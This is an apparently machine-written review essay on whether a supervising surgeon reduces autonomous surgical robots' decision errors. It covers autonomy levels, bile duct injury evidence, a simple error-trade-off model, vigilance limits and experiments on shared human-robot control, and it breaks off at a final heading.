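# Does a supervising surgeon reduce the decision errors of an autonomous surgical robot?

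## Supervised surgical robots and the errors they are meant to avoid

A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves instruments during an operation. Nearly all the robots in daily use are teleoperated, meaning that a surgeon sits at a console and the instruments inside the patient copy the surgeon's hand movements. Fiorini, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) report in *Concepts and Trends in Autonomy for Robot-Assisted Surgery* that more than 4,000 of these machines are in use. Engineers have also built robots that carry out part of an operation by themselves, such as milling a cavity in a thigh bone or sewing two ends of bowel together. This is called supervised autonomy when a surgeon approves the plan, watches, and steps in if something looks wrong.

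One argument for supervised autonomy is that an experienced supervising surgeon reduces decision errors, such as choosing the wrong plan or clipping the wrong duct. This is plausible, but for now it is a hypothesis that rests on indirect evidence, because no published trial appears to have compared the number of wrong decisions made with the same robot with and without a supervising surgeon.

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviews the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. The more autonomous ones limit risk by requiring a surgeon to review and decide what the robot will do. Lee and colleagues think this may be adequate for current robots but may not be for later ones. If supervising surgeons miss a large share of the robot's wrong decisions, the main safeguard is weaker than it appears.

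### From remote control to a robot that acts by itself

In teleoperation, the surgeon makes every decision. The software may scale the surgeon's movements down, but the instrument tip still moves as the surgeon intended. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, notes that the maker of the da Vinci, the best-known teleoperated robot, has therefore been able to argue that the surgeon bears all the responsibility unless the equipment breaks. The paper also distinguishes automatic machines, which follow fixed rules, adapt a little and fail when conditions change too much, from autonomous machines, which make new plans. The more planning the software does, the more decisions it can get wrong, and the more a supervisor has to check.

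Most writers rank surgical robots on a 0-to-5 scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, borrowed from self-driving cars. The examples below use Attanasio and colleagues' ratings for the two lowest levels and Lee and colleagues' ratings for the rest.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot copies the surgeon's movements | da Vinci |
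| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon moves the tool throughout; the robot guides or restrains it | Mako, an arm for joint replacement that blocks the cutter at the edge of the planned area |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon specifies a task and starts it; the robot performs it | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the treatment map is complete |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The software proposes a plan; the surgeon chooses, changes or approves it; the robot carries it out | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
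| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions and operates while a doctor supervises | No cleared device |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation with no human needed | No cleared device |

Yang and colleagues compare level 4 to a surgeon in training who operates while a senior colleague watches. In 2017 they called level 5 science fiction. Most cleared robots are still at the bottom of the autonomy scale.

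Sources often assign different levels of autonomy to the same system. Teleoperation is level 0 for Yang and colleagues but level 1 for Lee and colleagues, who reserve level 0 for operations without a robot. Yang and colleagues used suturing by the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an experimental machine that sews bowel, to illustrate level 2. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scale but puts STAR at level 3. Lee and colleagues rate bone milling supervised by a surgeon as level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) rates it level 4, along with laser eye surgery. *Surgery 4.0* also puts the cardiac pacemaker at level 5 "in all but name", since it senses and acts for years with no clinician involved.

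Level 3 is the most problematic level because sources disagree about the supervisor's job. Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues define the level by how the plan is made, with the software generating strategies and a human picking or approving one. Yang and colleagues add that the robot can then work without close oversight. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) uses the same level names as Lee and colleagues but defines a level 3 robot as one that performs entire tasks by itself while a surgeon oversees it and can intervene. In *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, Li (2019) uses level 3 for robots that perform specialist work and need continuous supervision, which is nearly the opposite of what Yang and colleagues wrote.

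So "level 3" can mean that a surgeon studies a plan before the first cut, with time to think. It can also mean that a surgeon has to spot a wrong decision while the robot is acting on it, perhaps in the seconds before the scissors close. A result from one setting may not hold in the other, and readers cannot tell from the level number alone which one a study tested.

### What a supervisor can do

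A supervising surgeon can first intervene before the operation, by approving or changing the robot's plan. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes how the CyberKnife, a radiotherapy robot, uses the patient's scans to plan how to aim its beams, and the surgeon adjusts that plan before treatment starts. This kind of approval suits bone, which keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. Soft tissue moves, so a surgeon may approve a good plan for a piece of bowel that then shifts before the needle reaches it.

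One remedy is for the robot to ask for approval more often, or even before every step. STAR does this to some extent. According to Rivero-Moreno and colleagues, it plans its stitches and waits for the operator's approval, and if the tissue then deforms or moves beyond a set threshold, it asks the surgeon whether a new plan is necessary. Each extra approval gives the surgeon another chance to review the robot's choice, but it also takes time, and a surgeon who has approved many requests in a row may review the next one less carefully.

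Between approvals, the supervisor watches the robot. With TSolution One, this means following the monitor and the cutting tool while the robot mills. Watching prevents errors only if it leads to an intervention, which is any act by which the supervisor changes what the robot does. The mildest intervention is a correction, in which the surgeon makes a small change, such as shifting the next stitch by a few millimetres, and the robot carries on. A stop can keep the robot from cutting the wrong structure, but it leaves open what should happen next, with the patient still on the table. In a takeover, the surgeon assumes full control and finishes the step, or the whole operation, by hand. Li argues that emergency stops are not enough and that supervisors need better ways to guide the robot.

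Either the surgeon or the robot can initiate a takeover. At level 4, as defined by Lee and colleagues, the robot requests help when its uncertainty passes the limit for safe operation. If it mistakes one duct for another with high confidence, it will not request help, and the surgeon has to notice the error unprompted. *The robotic PIANO* (2026), a review of human factors in robotic surgery, asks developers to state for each automated function who may override it, how the handover works, and who is accountable for supervising it.

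### The wrong duct and the slipped clip

A decision error is a wrong choice about what to do, or where or when to do it. Misreading the anatomy counts as a decision error when it leads to such a choice. An execution error occurs when a person or machine carries out a correct choice badly.

Gallbladder removal shows the difference between decision errors and execution errors. An experimental robot, SRT-H, has performed part of this operation by itself. The gallbladder is a pouch under the liver that stores bile. It drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and leaves the common duct alone. If the surgeon mistakes the common duct for the cystic duct, then clips and cuts it just as planned, that is a decision error. If the surgeon picks the right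 duct but the clip slips off and bile leaks into the abdomen, that is an execution error.

Injuries to the main bile ducts are rare but serious. Estimates for keyhole surgery range from about 0.1% of operations in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003) to 0.3 to 0.7% in *When Critical View of Safety Fails* (2023). To learn why surgeons cut the wrong thing, Way, Stewart and colleagues reviewed the records of 252 patients referred to them with major injuries. They had unedited videotapes of 22 of the operations.

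They sorted the causes by explicit criteria. An injury counted as misperception if the surgeon deliberately cut one duct believing it was another, or hit an unseen duct while dissecting at what seemed a safe distance from it. It counted as faulty decision-making or knowledge if the surgeon departed from the accepted technique, or should not have attempted keyhole surgery in that setting. Clumsy dissection, or an accidental cut into a duct the surgeon had already identified, counted as a fault of skill. Misperception was the primary cause in 97% of cases and a fault of skill in 3%. In the most common pattern, which accounted for 61% of the injuries, the surgeon cut right through the common duct after mistaking it for the cystic duct.

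Way and colleagues conclude that the surgeons erred mainly because they misperceived what they saw, and only partly through poor judgement, so they would not call these decision errors. The distinction matters less for someone supervising a robot, who must prevent a deliberate cut in the wrong place in either case.

The 97% figure needs careful interpretation, though. Way and colleagues excluded bile leaks from the cystic duct, which are what a slipped clip causes. Their figure therefore describes injuries to the main ducts, and misperception must account for a smaller share of everything that goes wrong in gallbladder surgery. They also knew the outcome of each case when they classified it.

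Whether the surgeons noticed the injury during the operation is even more relevant to supervision. In 188 of the 252 operations (75%), the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury, and someone spotted the problem early enough to limit the damage in only 15. Sixty of the patients had a routine cholangiogram, an X-ray of the bile ducts taken with dye during the operation. The injury was visible in 43 of these X-rays, and the surgeons read nine of those 43 correctly. When surgeons ordered the X-ray because something already seemed wrong, they read 17 of 18 correctly.

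The evidence was on the screen both times, and Way and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against a judgement one has already made. Some of the gap comes from the sample, which includes only operations that ended in injury and so leaves out those in which an X-ray saved the duct. Even so, 34 missed X-rays is a lot. On eight of the videotapes, the duct coming down from the liver was visible during the dissection. Four surgeons detected it and four did not, and Way and colleagues could find no difference on the tapes to explain why.

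A surgeon who supervises a robot may keep a more open mind about the duct because the surgeon did not choose it. But a surgeon who has just approved the robot's choice has also committed to it.

Way and colleagues warn that misperception will not explain every kind of complication. *Analysis of Human Performance Deficiencies Associated With Surgical Adverse Events* (Suliburk, Buck and colleagues, 2019) covers a wider sample of 5,365 operations at three hospitals in the first half of 2018. At weekly meetings, surgeons in training presented the complications to their colleagues and proposed what had gone wrong, and the meeting and a panel of investigators decided the classification together. Human error contributed to 106 of the 188 adverse events. Many of these cases involved more than one error, making 192 errors in total. Suliburk and colleagues class 99 (52%) as cognitive and 37 (19%) as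 technical.

Their largest category, "execution", contains 98 failings, but 61 of them are failures of recognition, attention or memory rather than slips of the hand. A rough re-sorting gives 91 probable decision errors (47% of the total), made up of 55 failures of planning and problem-solving and 36 failures to recognise something. The 37 technical errors are execution errors. The remaining third are lapses of attention and memory, poor communication and teamwork, and broken rules, which could be decision errors, execution errors or neither.

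In 13 of the 37 cases of technical error, the panel found that a cognitive error had come first. In one operation, a phone call distracted the surgeon, and a serious technical mistake followed.

These figures cover care before and after surgery as well as during it, so they include choices that a robot's supervisor would never face. They also depend on what surgeons were willing to report about their own cases. The ranking of error types is also disputed. Loftus and colleagues (2020) rank technical errors as the leading cause of preventable harm to surgical patients, with errors of diagnosis and judgement second. Part of that disagreement is probably about whether misreading an anatomical structure counts as a technical error or an error of judgement. Wrong decisions seem to make up a large part of surgical error, though the share depends on the operation and on who classifies the errors.

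### Who makes up for whose mistakes

Numbers like these can be used to argue for robots. Surgeons get tired, lose concentration and misjudge what they see, so a machine that took over part of the work might spare patients some of the harm. Fiorini and colleagues list poor decision-making among the human failings that automation might compensate for, and Loftus and colleagues call human dexterity and decision-making "biologically limited". *A human in the loop in surgery automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes robots as free of fatigue and momentary lapses of attention. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues, 2026) links adverse events to surgeons' experience, their awareness of the patient's anatomy and how quickly they react when a decision is due. Respondents in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues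 in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026) also commonly thought of such robots as more "objective" than surgeons, though their expectations are not evidence of how robots perform.

Fiorini and colleagues write in their review that "surgeon-assist" has the potential to reduce tedium and increase consistency. They compare it to lane-keeping, cruise control and parking aids, which help with driving but don't choose the route. Citing the review as support for fewer decision errors under supervised autonomy means joining two separate passages, and in neither does the supervising surgeon prevent the errors. The performance results that writers quote tend to have the same limit. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues report that supervised robots can outperform expert surgeons in efficacy and consistency, and their main example is stitching.

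The claim about supervision is instead that the robot makes poor decisions and the surgeon makes up for them. Li makes the clearest case, arguing that experts should act as "guardians" of the machine because robots are unreliable in complicated surroundings and expert opinion is the gold standard. Yip and Das divide the labour the same way in a table that credits humans with good judgement but limited precision, and robots with good precision but no judgement. They conclude that surgeons are better suited to planning before an operation, and that supervision keeps the surgeon in charge of decisions while the robot carries out the movements. "No judgement" was a fair description of a bone-milling robot in 2017, but it fits less well now that experimental robots run on learned programs that select the next step. Even so, the claim requires only that the robot makes some wrong choices that a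 surgeon would catch.

The two arguments require different comparisons. Showing that a robot makes up for a surgeon's failings requires comparing the supervised robot with a surgeon operating alone, while showing that a surgeon makes up for the robot's failings requires comparing it with the same robot unsupervised. Success in one comparison proves little about the other. A very good robot could beat surgeons even if its supervisor contributed nothing. An excellent supervisor could also rescue a poor robot in every operation and still get worse results than by operating alone.

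The case for supervision is also in some tension with the case for automation, because it relies on experienced surgeons to notice when a machine misreads anatomy, while the case for automation starts from the finding that experienced surgeons misread anatomy themselves and fail to notice. Way and colleagues trace the typical duct injury to the limits of keyhole surgery, above all the loss of touch, and to the way the common duct lies against the gallbladder in certain patients, which makes it look like the cystic duct. A supervisor looking through the same camera gets the same misleading picture. A robot that learned from recordings of surgeons might well make errors on the same patients whose anatomy misleads its supervisor. For supervision to reduce decision errors, the surgeon has to be right in a fair number of the cases where the robot is wrong, act in time, and not spoil too many of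 the steps the robot had right.

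## When a supervisor lowers the error rate and when not: a calculation

A supervising surgeon can remove a robot's errors, but can also add some by stepping in when the robot was right. A simple model illustrates this trade-off. Its results do not come from any published study, and its input values are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The model compares the same robot with and without a supervisor, so it cannot show whether either does better than a surgeon operating alone.

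### The model

Suppose that an operation consists of separate steps, such as placing a clip or a stitch, and that the robot gets each step either right or wrong. The model needs five quantities:

- *e* is the chance that the robot's step is wrong.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of wrong steps that the surgeon notices in time to act.
- *c* is the chance that the surgeon's correction then works.
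- *v* is the rate of unneeded interventions, the share of right steps in which the surgeon intervenes anyway.
- *h* is the chance that an unneeded intervention causes an error.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must tell real signs of trouble from harmless ones. In those terms, *d* is the hit rate and *v* is the false-alarm rate. They warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors. Some evidence of this comes from robots outside surgery. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites a comparison of search-and-rescue robots with and without human operators. The operators helped when they redirected robots to cover more ground, but some of their interventions were unneeded or made things worse.

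The surgeon notices and fixes a fraction *dc* of the robot's errors, which leaves *e*(1 − *dc*). The robot is right in the other 1 − *e* of the steps, and the surgeon spoils a fraction *vh* of those. The error rate under supervision is the sum of the two:

*e*(1 − *dc*) + (1 − *e*)*vh*

Without the surgeon, the error rate is simply *e*. Supervision helps when the sum is smaller than *e*, which simplifies to:

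*edc* > (1 − *e*)*vh*

The left side is the errors the surgeon removes, and the right side is the errors the surgeon adds. As the robot improves, the left side shrinks towards zero while the right side hardly changes.

### Two robots with the same supervisor

In this example, a surgeon notices 80% of the robot's errors and fixes 90% of those (*d* = 0.8, *c* = 0.9). The surgeon also intervenes in 5% of the steps that the robot got right, and one in ten of those interventions causes an error (*v* = 0.05, *h* = 0.1).

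| | Robot wrong in 5% of steps | Robot wrong in 0.5% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's errors in 1,000 steps | 50 | 5 |
| Errors the surgeon fixes | 36 | 3.6 |
| Errors the surgeon adds | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Errors that remain under supervision | 18.8 | 6.4 |
| Chance of at least one error in 20 steps, unsupervised | 64% | 9.5% |
| Chance of at least one error in 20 steps, supervised | 32% | 12% |

Supervision lowers the first robot's error rate from 5% to about 1.9% per step. The same surgeon raises the second robot's rate from 0.5% to about 0.64%. Supervision makes no difference when the robot's own error rate is *e* = *vh*/(*dc* + *vh*), or about 0.7%. In the last two rows, errors in different steps are assumed to be independent, so the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is 1 minus the 20th power of the chance of getting one step right.

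Supervision can still help a good robot, because the result for the second robot depends heavily on *h*. If only one unneeded intervention in 100 caused an error, the break-even would fall to about 0.07%, and supervision would cut the second robot's error rate to about 0.19%. A pause to take another look probably has a very low *h*, while taking over halfway through a stitch could have a much higher one.

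The model also gives all errors equal weight. A surgeon who prevents one cut through the common bile duct but causes two badly placed stitches has increased the number of errors, yet most patients would prefer that outcome. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports major bile duct injuries in about 0.15 to 0.36% of gallbladder removals in recent large series. A robot that cut the wrong duct at that rate would be well below the 0.7% break-even. Even so, a surgeon's check before the cut would probably be worthwhile, because it carries little risk of injuring the duct.

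### One error leads to another

The errors in an operation are probably not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of software agents that carry out long tasks, distinguishes three ways errors build up. More steps mean more chances to err, a wrong intermediate result can stay in use, and one error can cause several later ones. The 20-step figures account for only the first.

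Bile duct injuries show how one error can lead to others. Way and colleagues found that once surgeons had mistaken the common duct for the cystic duct, they interpreted whatever they saw next to fit that belief. Surgeons took a further duct for an "accessory" duct, and the artery to the right side of the liver for the small artery to the gallbladder. The surgeons injured that larger artery in 27% of these cases. Robots have a similar weakness. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that errors compound when policies (the learned programs that choose a robot's next action) learn only from recorded demonstrations.

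If one error makes later ones more likely, 64% of the first robot's operations will still contain an error, because the chance of a first error is unchanged. But the operations that go wrong will contain more errors, and a surgeon who catches the first one prevents several, so supervision is more valuable than the model predicts. If errors instead cluster in patients with confusing anatomy, fewer than 64% of operations will contain an error, but the surgeon is also most likely to be confused in those operations.

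### When the surgeon makes the same mistake

A surgeon who relies on the same camera image as the robot may misread it in the same way. Watching longer does not always help. On the videotapes Way and colleagues reviewed, the common duct looked more and more like the cystic duct as the surgeon freed it from surrounding tissue, because it moved with the gallbladder.

Nuclear engineers have a standard method for calculating with linked failures, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook. It raises the chance that a second task fails if the first one has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that THERP's equations for this all fit one formula. If *k* is the chance that the second task fails on its own, and *a* is the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, the chance that it fails after a first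 failure is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*.

THERP covers human actions, but the formula extends easily to a robot and its supervisor. The first failure is the robot's error and the second is the surgeon's failure to notice it, so *k* is 1 − *d*, or 20% in the example. Dependence lowers the detection rate from *d* to (1 − *a*)*d*. At THERP's "high dependence" level, *a* is 0.5, so the surgeon notices only 40% of the robot's errors. The first robot's supervised error rate rises from 1.9% to 3.7%, and the break-even roughly doubles, to 1.4%. At complete dependence, the surgeon notices none of the robot's errors and can only add new ones.

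Nobody knows the right value of *a* for surgery. Yang and Park note that even the original THERP values had no documented basis, though engineers have used them for over 40 years. They estimated values from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions by students starting up a simulated nuclear plant, but each estimate is based on only one or two cases in which both actions failed. Dependence tended to be lower when the two actions used different parts of the display, which would fit the idea that a surgeon needs a source of information other than the robot's camera. This evidence is weak, though, and surgeons in Way and colleagues' sample misread most of the routine X-rays that showed an injury.

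The detection rate *d* already allows for shared mistakes if researchers measure it on errors the robot actually makes. Researchers who instead plant errors that are easy to see will overestimate it.

### Too fast to stop, too late to undo

To prevent harm, the surgeon has to notice the error, decide what to do and act before the instrument does damage. Pfister, Lue and colleagues (2014) measured the quickest part of this in *Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices*. They asked 47 medical students and eye surgeons to look through a microscope and release a switch when a green light came on. By hand, this took 318 milliseconds on average, and experience made no significant difference. The software discarded any response slower than half a second. A surgeon who has to recognise a wrong duct will need longer, because the participants knew the light was coming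 and had nothing to judge.

Driving may be a better guide to a supervisor's response time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* puts the average time that drivers need to take over after a warning at about 2.7 seconds. In its own road tests, two cars gave the warning only about half a second before they left their lane. At an assumed speed of 10 mm a second, an instrument tip would travel about 3 mm before a person released Pfister and colleagues' switch, and about 27 mm before a driver took over. *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) reports that the robot's controller updates 100 to 1,000 times a second, so it would update at least 30 times before the average participant released the switch.

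A surgeon can make up some of this time by anticipating the robot, but *Early Failure Detection* describes this as a heavy burden because the supervisor has to watch continuously and predict correctly what the robot will do next. Bainbridge (1983) went further in *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on people who supervise automated industrial plants, arguing that failures which develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Surgery has the advantage that a robot can often hold still while the surgeon thinks, but this helps only if something stops the robot before it cuts.

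The chance that a correction works, *c*, also depends on the step. A surgeon can take out a bad stitch and place another, but cannot reverse a cut. Even when surgeons in Way and colleagues' sample recognised an injury during the operation, it was usually too late to limit the damage. Two of the surgeons who read a routine X-ray correctly had cut the duct before the film was ready. These cases show that noticing a wrong cut afterwards can help very little, but they can't be used to estimate *c*, because the sample leaves out every mistake that a surgeon caught before it did harm.

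A better robot may also make its supervisor worse at taking over. Bainbridge noted that manual skills fade without use, and that someone who has to act quickly has very little information to act on. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis which found that, with more automation, people did better in routine work and had less to do, but did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. So *c* may fall as *e* falls, although the worked example keeps *c* at 90% for both robots.

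### Errors too rare to notice

The example also assumes that the surgeon notices 80% of errors whether the robot errs once in 20 steps or once in 200. This is doubtful. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that automatic alarms have to do it. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review in which performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in several occupations, though they accept that experienced operators can partly compensate.

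A robot operating inside the abdomen gives a surgeon more to look at than a steady dial does, so these time limits may not apply. But people also miss rare things when they are busy searching. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it affects radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. In laboratory searches cited by *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets when targets appeared in 10% of trials or fewer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment that added test cases to the normal work of a 14-radiologist practice, where about 1% of the cases then showed cancer. The radiologists missed more cancers there than in a laboratory session in which cancers were common.

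*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to say that they see one, so false alarms fall along with hits. In the model, *d* and *v* would then fall together. The break-even depends on their ratio, so rarity turns a helpful supervisor into a harmful one only if *d* falls by a larger proportion than *v*. If both halve, the break-even stays the same, but the surgeon makes less difference, whether helpful or harmful. For example, the second robot's supervised error rate would go from 0.64% to 0.57%, still above the 0.5% without a supervisor.

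A surgeon who trusts the robot may notice fewer of its errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people noticed fewer of a system's failures when the system was more reliable. The surgeon will presumably also interrupt the robot less often when it is right. Trust could therefore lower both rates, and only measurements on surgeons can show which falls more.

### What each kind of study can measure

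*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes success rate as probably the most universal measure of a surgical robot's performance, but one that does not account for how the robot reached the result. If a surgeon was supervising, the success rate therefore combines all five quantities. Different kinds of study can separate some of them.

| Kind of study | What it can measure |
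|---|---|
| Trials on artificial tissue, organs or animals that record every first attempt | *e*, and how often the surgeon intervenes |
| Experiments that vary the surgeon's share of control | The total error rate at each level of control |
| Tests with planted machine errors | *d* and *v*, because the researchers know which steps are wrong |
| Simulated failures in which the surgeon has to take over | *c*, and reaction time |
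| Hospital records | Harm to patients under supervision, with no figure for the same robot unsupervised |

The chance that an unneeded intervention causes an error, *h*, is the hardest to measure. When a surgeon stops a robot during a real operation, nobody sees what it would have done next, so researchers often cannot tell whether the intervention was needed. In a simulator, they can rerun the same step without the surgeon and compare the outcomes.

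## Experiments that vary how much the human controls

No published study appears to have counted a surgical robot's wrong decisions both with and without a supervising surgeon. The closest experiments measured dropped objects, collisions or time, and most recruited students or engineers.

The wider literature on robots that assist surgeons has the same gap. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 experiments, and in about 70% of them the robot only moved the camera. The outcomes it lists are mostly time, workload and accuracy, and none is a count of wrong surgical decisions. The review left out 41 papers that reported nothing about the people involved, so it doesn't cover the whole literature.

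### Spoken commands and dropped rings

The closest comparison is *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (Zhou, Cabrera and Wachs, 2017). The study used a two-armed robot called Taurus and two exercises from a standard training course in keyhole surgery. In the first, the robot made a horizontal cut with a scalpel. In the second, it moved three rings across a pegboard.

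Ten engineering students took part, and each did five runs with each of two control interfaces, out of five in all. With a keyboard, the student commanded every small movement. With one of three hand-tracking devices, the student guided the robot along each stretch of its path. With speech, the student named a whole action and the robot worked out the movements. Zhou and colleagues also ran the robot with no human input. These are their results for the rings:

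| What the person did | Interface | Average time (s) | Average drops per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 60.6 | 0.70 |
| Named each action | Speech | 77.1 | 0.20 |
| Guided each stretch of movement | Hydra | 107.9 | 0.20 |
| Guided each stretch of movement | Omega | 121.3 | 0.20 |
| Guided each stretch of movement | Leap Motion | 360.2 | 1.30 |
| Commanded each small movement | Keyboard | 271.9 | 0.15 |

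When a person gave it spoken commands, the robot dropped 71% fewer rings than it did alone, a statistically significant difference, but took 27% longer. In the cutting exercise, computer control kept the blade closest to the intended line and at the steadiest depth. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a robot can do a simple task with minimal supervision, while a harder one benefits from more human involvement and takes longer.

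The ring results only partly support that conclusion. The Leap Motion gave students the same level of control as the Hydra and the Omega, but students using it dropped more rings than the robot did alone. A bad interface can apparently cancel the benefit of involving a person. Zhou and colleagues paired each level of control with particular interfaces, so their experiment can't separate the effects of control and interface.

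The experiment is also weak evidence about decision errors. The students knew which rings to move and where to put them, so a drop was an execution error. When a student named each action, the robot waited for the next command, so the student wasn't supervising an autonomous robot. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate the detection rate in the error model. It does show that a person with no surgical training can reduce how often a robot drops rings, though the task takes somewhat longer.

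### Robots that take over part of the task

Three years later, *Supervised Semi-Autonomous Control for Surgical Robot Based on Bayesian Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a looser kind of supervision on a similar exercise in a simulator. The person did the delicate parts, gripping and placing the object, and the robot carried it along a path learned from demonstrations. If the person pushed the control handle during an automatic movement, the push bent the path but didn't stop the robot.

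Six people took part, two of whom had used the simulator before. Compared with full manual control, the semi-autonomous mode halved both the distance their hands travelled, from 4.72 to 2.37 metres, and the number of times they had to disengage and reposition the handle, from about 16 to 8. Chen and colleagues did not count errors, and they found no significant change in the time taken (107 seconds under manual control, 111 in semi-autonomous mode).

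Chen and colleagues varied a setting that determines how strongly the person's push affects the robot. They were studying how to make the controls comfortable, so they tested only values between 0.6 and 1.8. At zero, the robot follows its own path however the person pushes. Running the automatic movements at zero and again at the normal setting could have isolated the supervisor's contribution by comparing the same robot with and without correction.

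*Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model* (Marinho, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) tested six eye surgeons, each with more than ten years' experience of operating on the retina. The surgeons had to use a needle to touch five red points on the back of a model eye. In one mode, they controlled both the needle and a light remotely. In a shared mode, they moved the needle while the robot kept it lit. Three surgeons started with each mode, and all six did the task by hand last. In a separate experiment, the robot did the whole task alone.

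| Median result | By hand | Remote control | Shared | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target (micrometres) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Force on the retina (millinewtons) | 25 | 61 | 38 | 49 |
| Time (s) | 46 | 72 | 75 | 257 |

The robot appears to be the most accurate, but Marinho and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the surgeons because the protocols differed. Its figures also come only from the five of seven runs that they counted as successful. In the other two, the controller had to stop partway. They attribute such failures to problems with the camera image, caused for example by bubbles on the needle or damage to the model eye. Even in the successful runs, the needle stopped short of the retina at 8 of the 25 points.

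A surgeon watching the screen might well have noticed a bubble, or a needle that had not touched anything. The experiment had the right participants to test this, but they had no robot decisions to supervise. In the shared mode the robot only held the light, and in the autonomous mode no surgeon was involved. The red dots also removed the decision about where to put the needle.

### People and software as partners

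In *Cooperative Assistance in Robotic Surgery through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues (2021) ran the same software alone and alongside people in a simulation of one step of gallbladder removal. A gripper lifts the gallbladder to uncover a target, and a hook that cuts with electric current then has to touch the target without hitting the liver or the gallbladder. They trained a separate program for each instrument by trial and error.

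The three human participants used game controllers. A surgeon with six years' experience worked alone, switching between the two instruments. A surgeon in training and a medical student worked as a pair and then swapped instruments. In six mixed teams, one of these three people controlled one instrument and the software controlled the other. Each team practised until it stopped improving and then did ten scored runs. The software also did 500 runs by itself.

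The all-human teams took 13 to 20 seconds on average, the mixed teams took 5 to 10, and the software alone took 5.3. The fastest mixed teams had a person on the gripper and software on the hook.

The human teams and mixed teams succeeded in every run, while the software alone succeeded in 99.8% of runs. This difference doesn't show that people prevented failures, because the mixed teams did only 60 runs in total, and software with a 99.8% success rate has an 89% chance of completing 60 runs without a failure.

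Mixed teams had 45 to 98% fewer collisions than human teams, but one or two bad runs by the surgeon account for much of the apparent difference. The surgeon's instruments were in collision for an average of about 20 simulation steps per run, where each step is a thirtieth of a second. The spread that Scheikl and colleagues report is possible only if each type of collision occurred in just one of the surgeon's ten runs. The software alone averaged about 0.4 steps, and four of the six mixed teams averaged more.

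There was no sign in the simulation that human involvement improved on the software alone. However, the people were partners who controlled their own instrument and had no control over the software's. A white sphere marked the target, so neither partner had to identify any anatomy. The software had also trained in the same simulation where Scheikl and colleagues tested it, which is a large advantage over a person using a game controller.

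In the practice runs, the program that controlled the hook sometimes could not recover when its human partner did something unexpected. A supervising surgeon's correction is also likely to be unexpected, so a robot may handle it badly even when the correction is right.

In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) had a person and a robot push the same simulated instrument around an obstacle at the same time, with their forces added together. During training, a computer program stood in for the person. In some versions the program followed a simple fixed rule, and in others it learned alongside the robot.

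Two real operators then replaced the stand-in. The robots trained with the fixed rule were faster, succeeded in every recorded trial, and pushed against the operator less than those trained with a learning partner. Two operators are too few for firm conclusions, and steering around an obstacle is easier than choosing a duct. Still, if a robot pushes back against its supervisor, even a timely correction might not work, which would lower the model's probability *c*.

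### A surgeon sewing with a robot assistant

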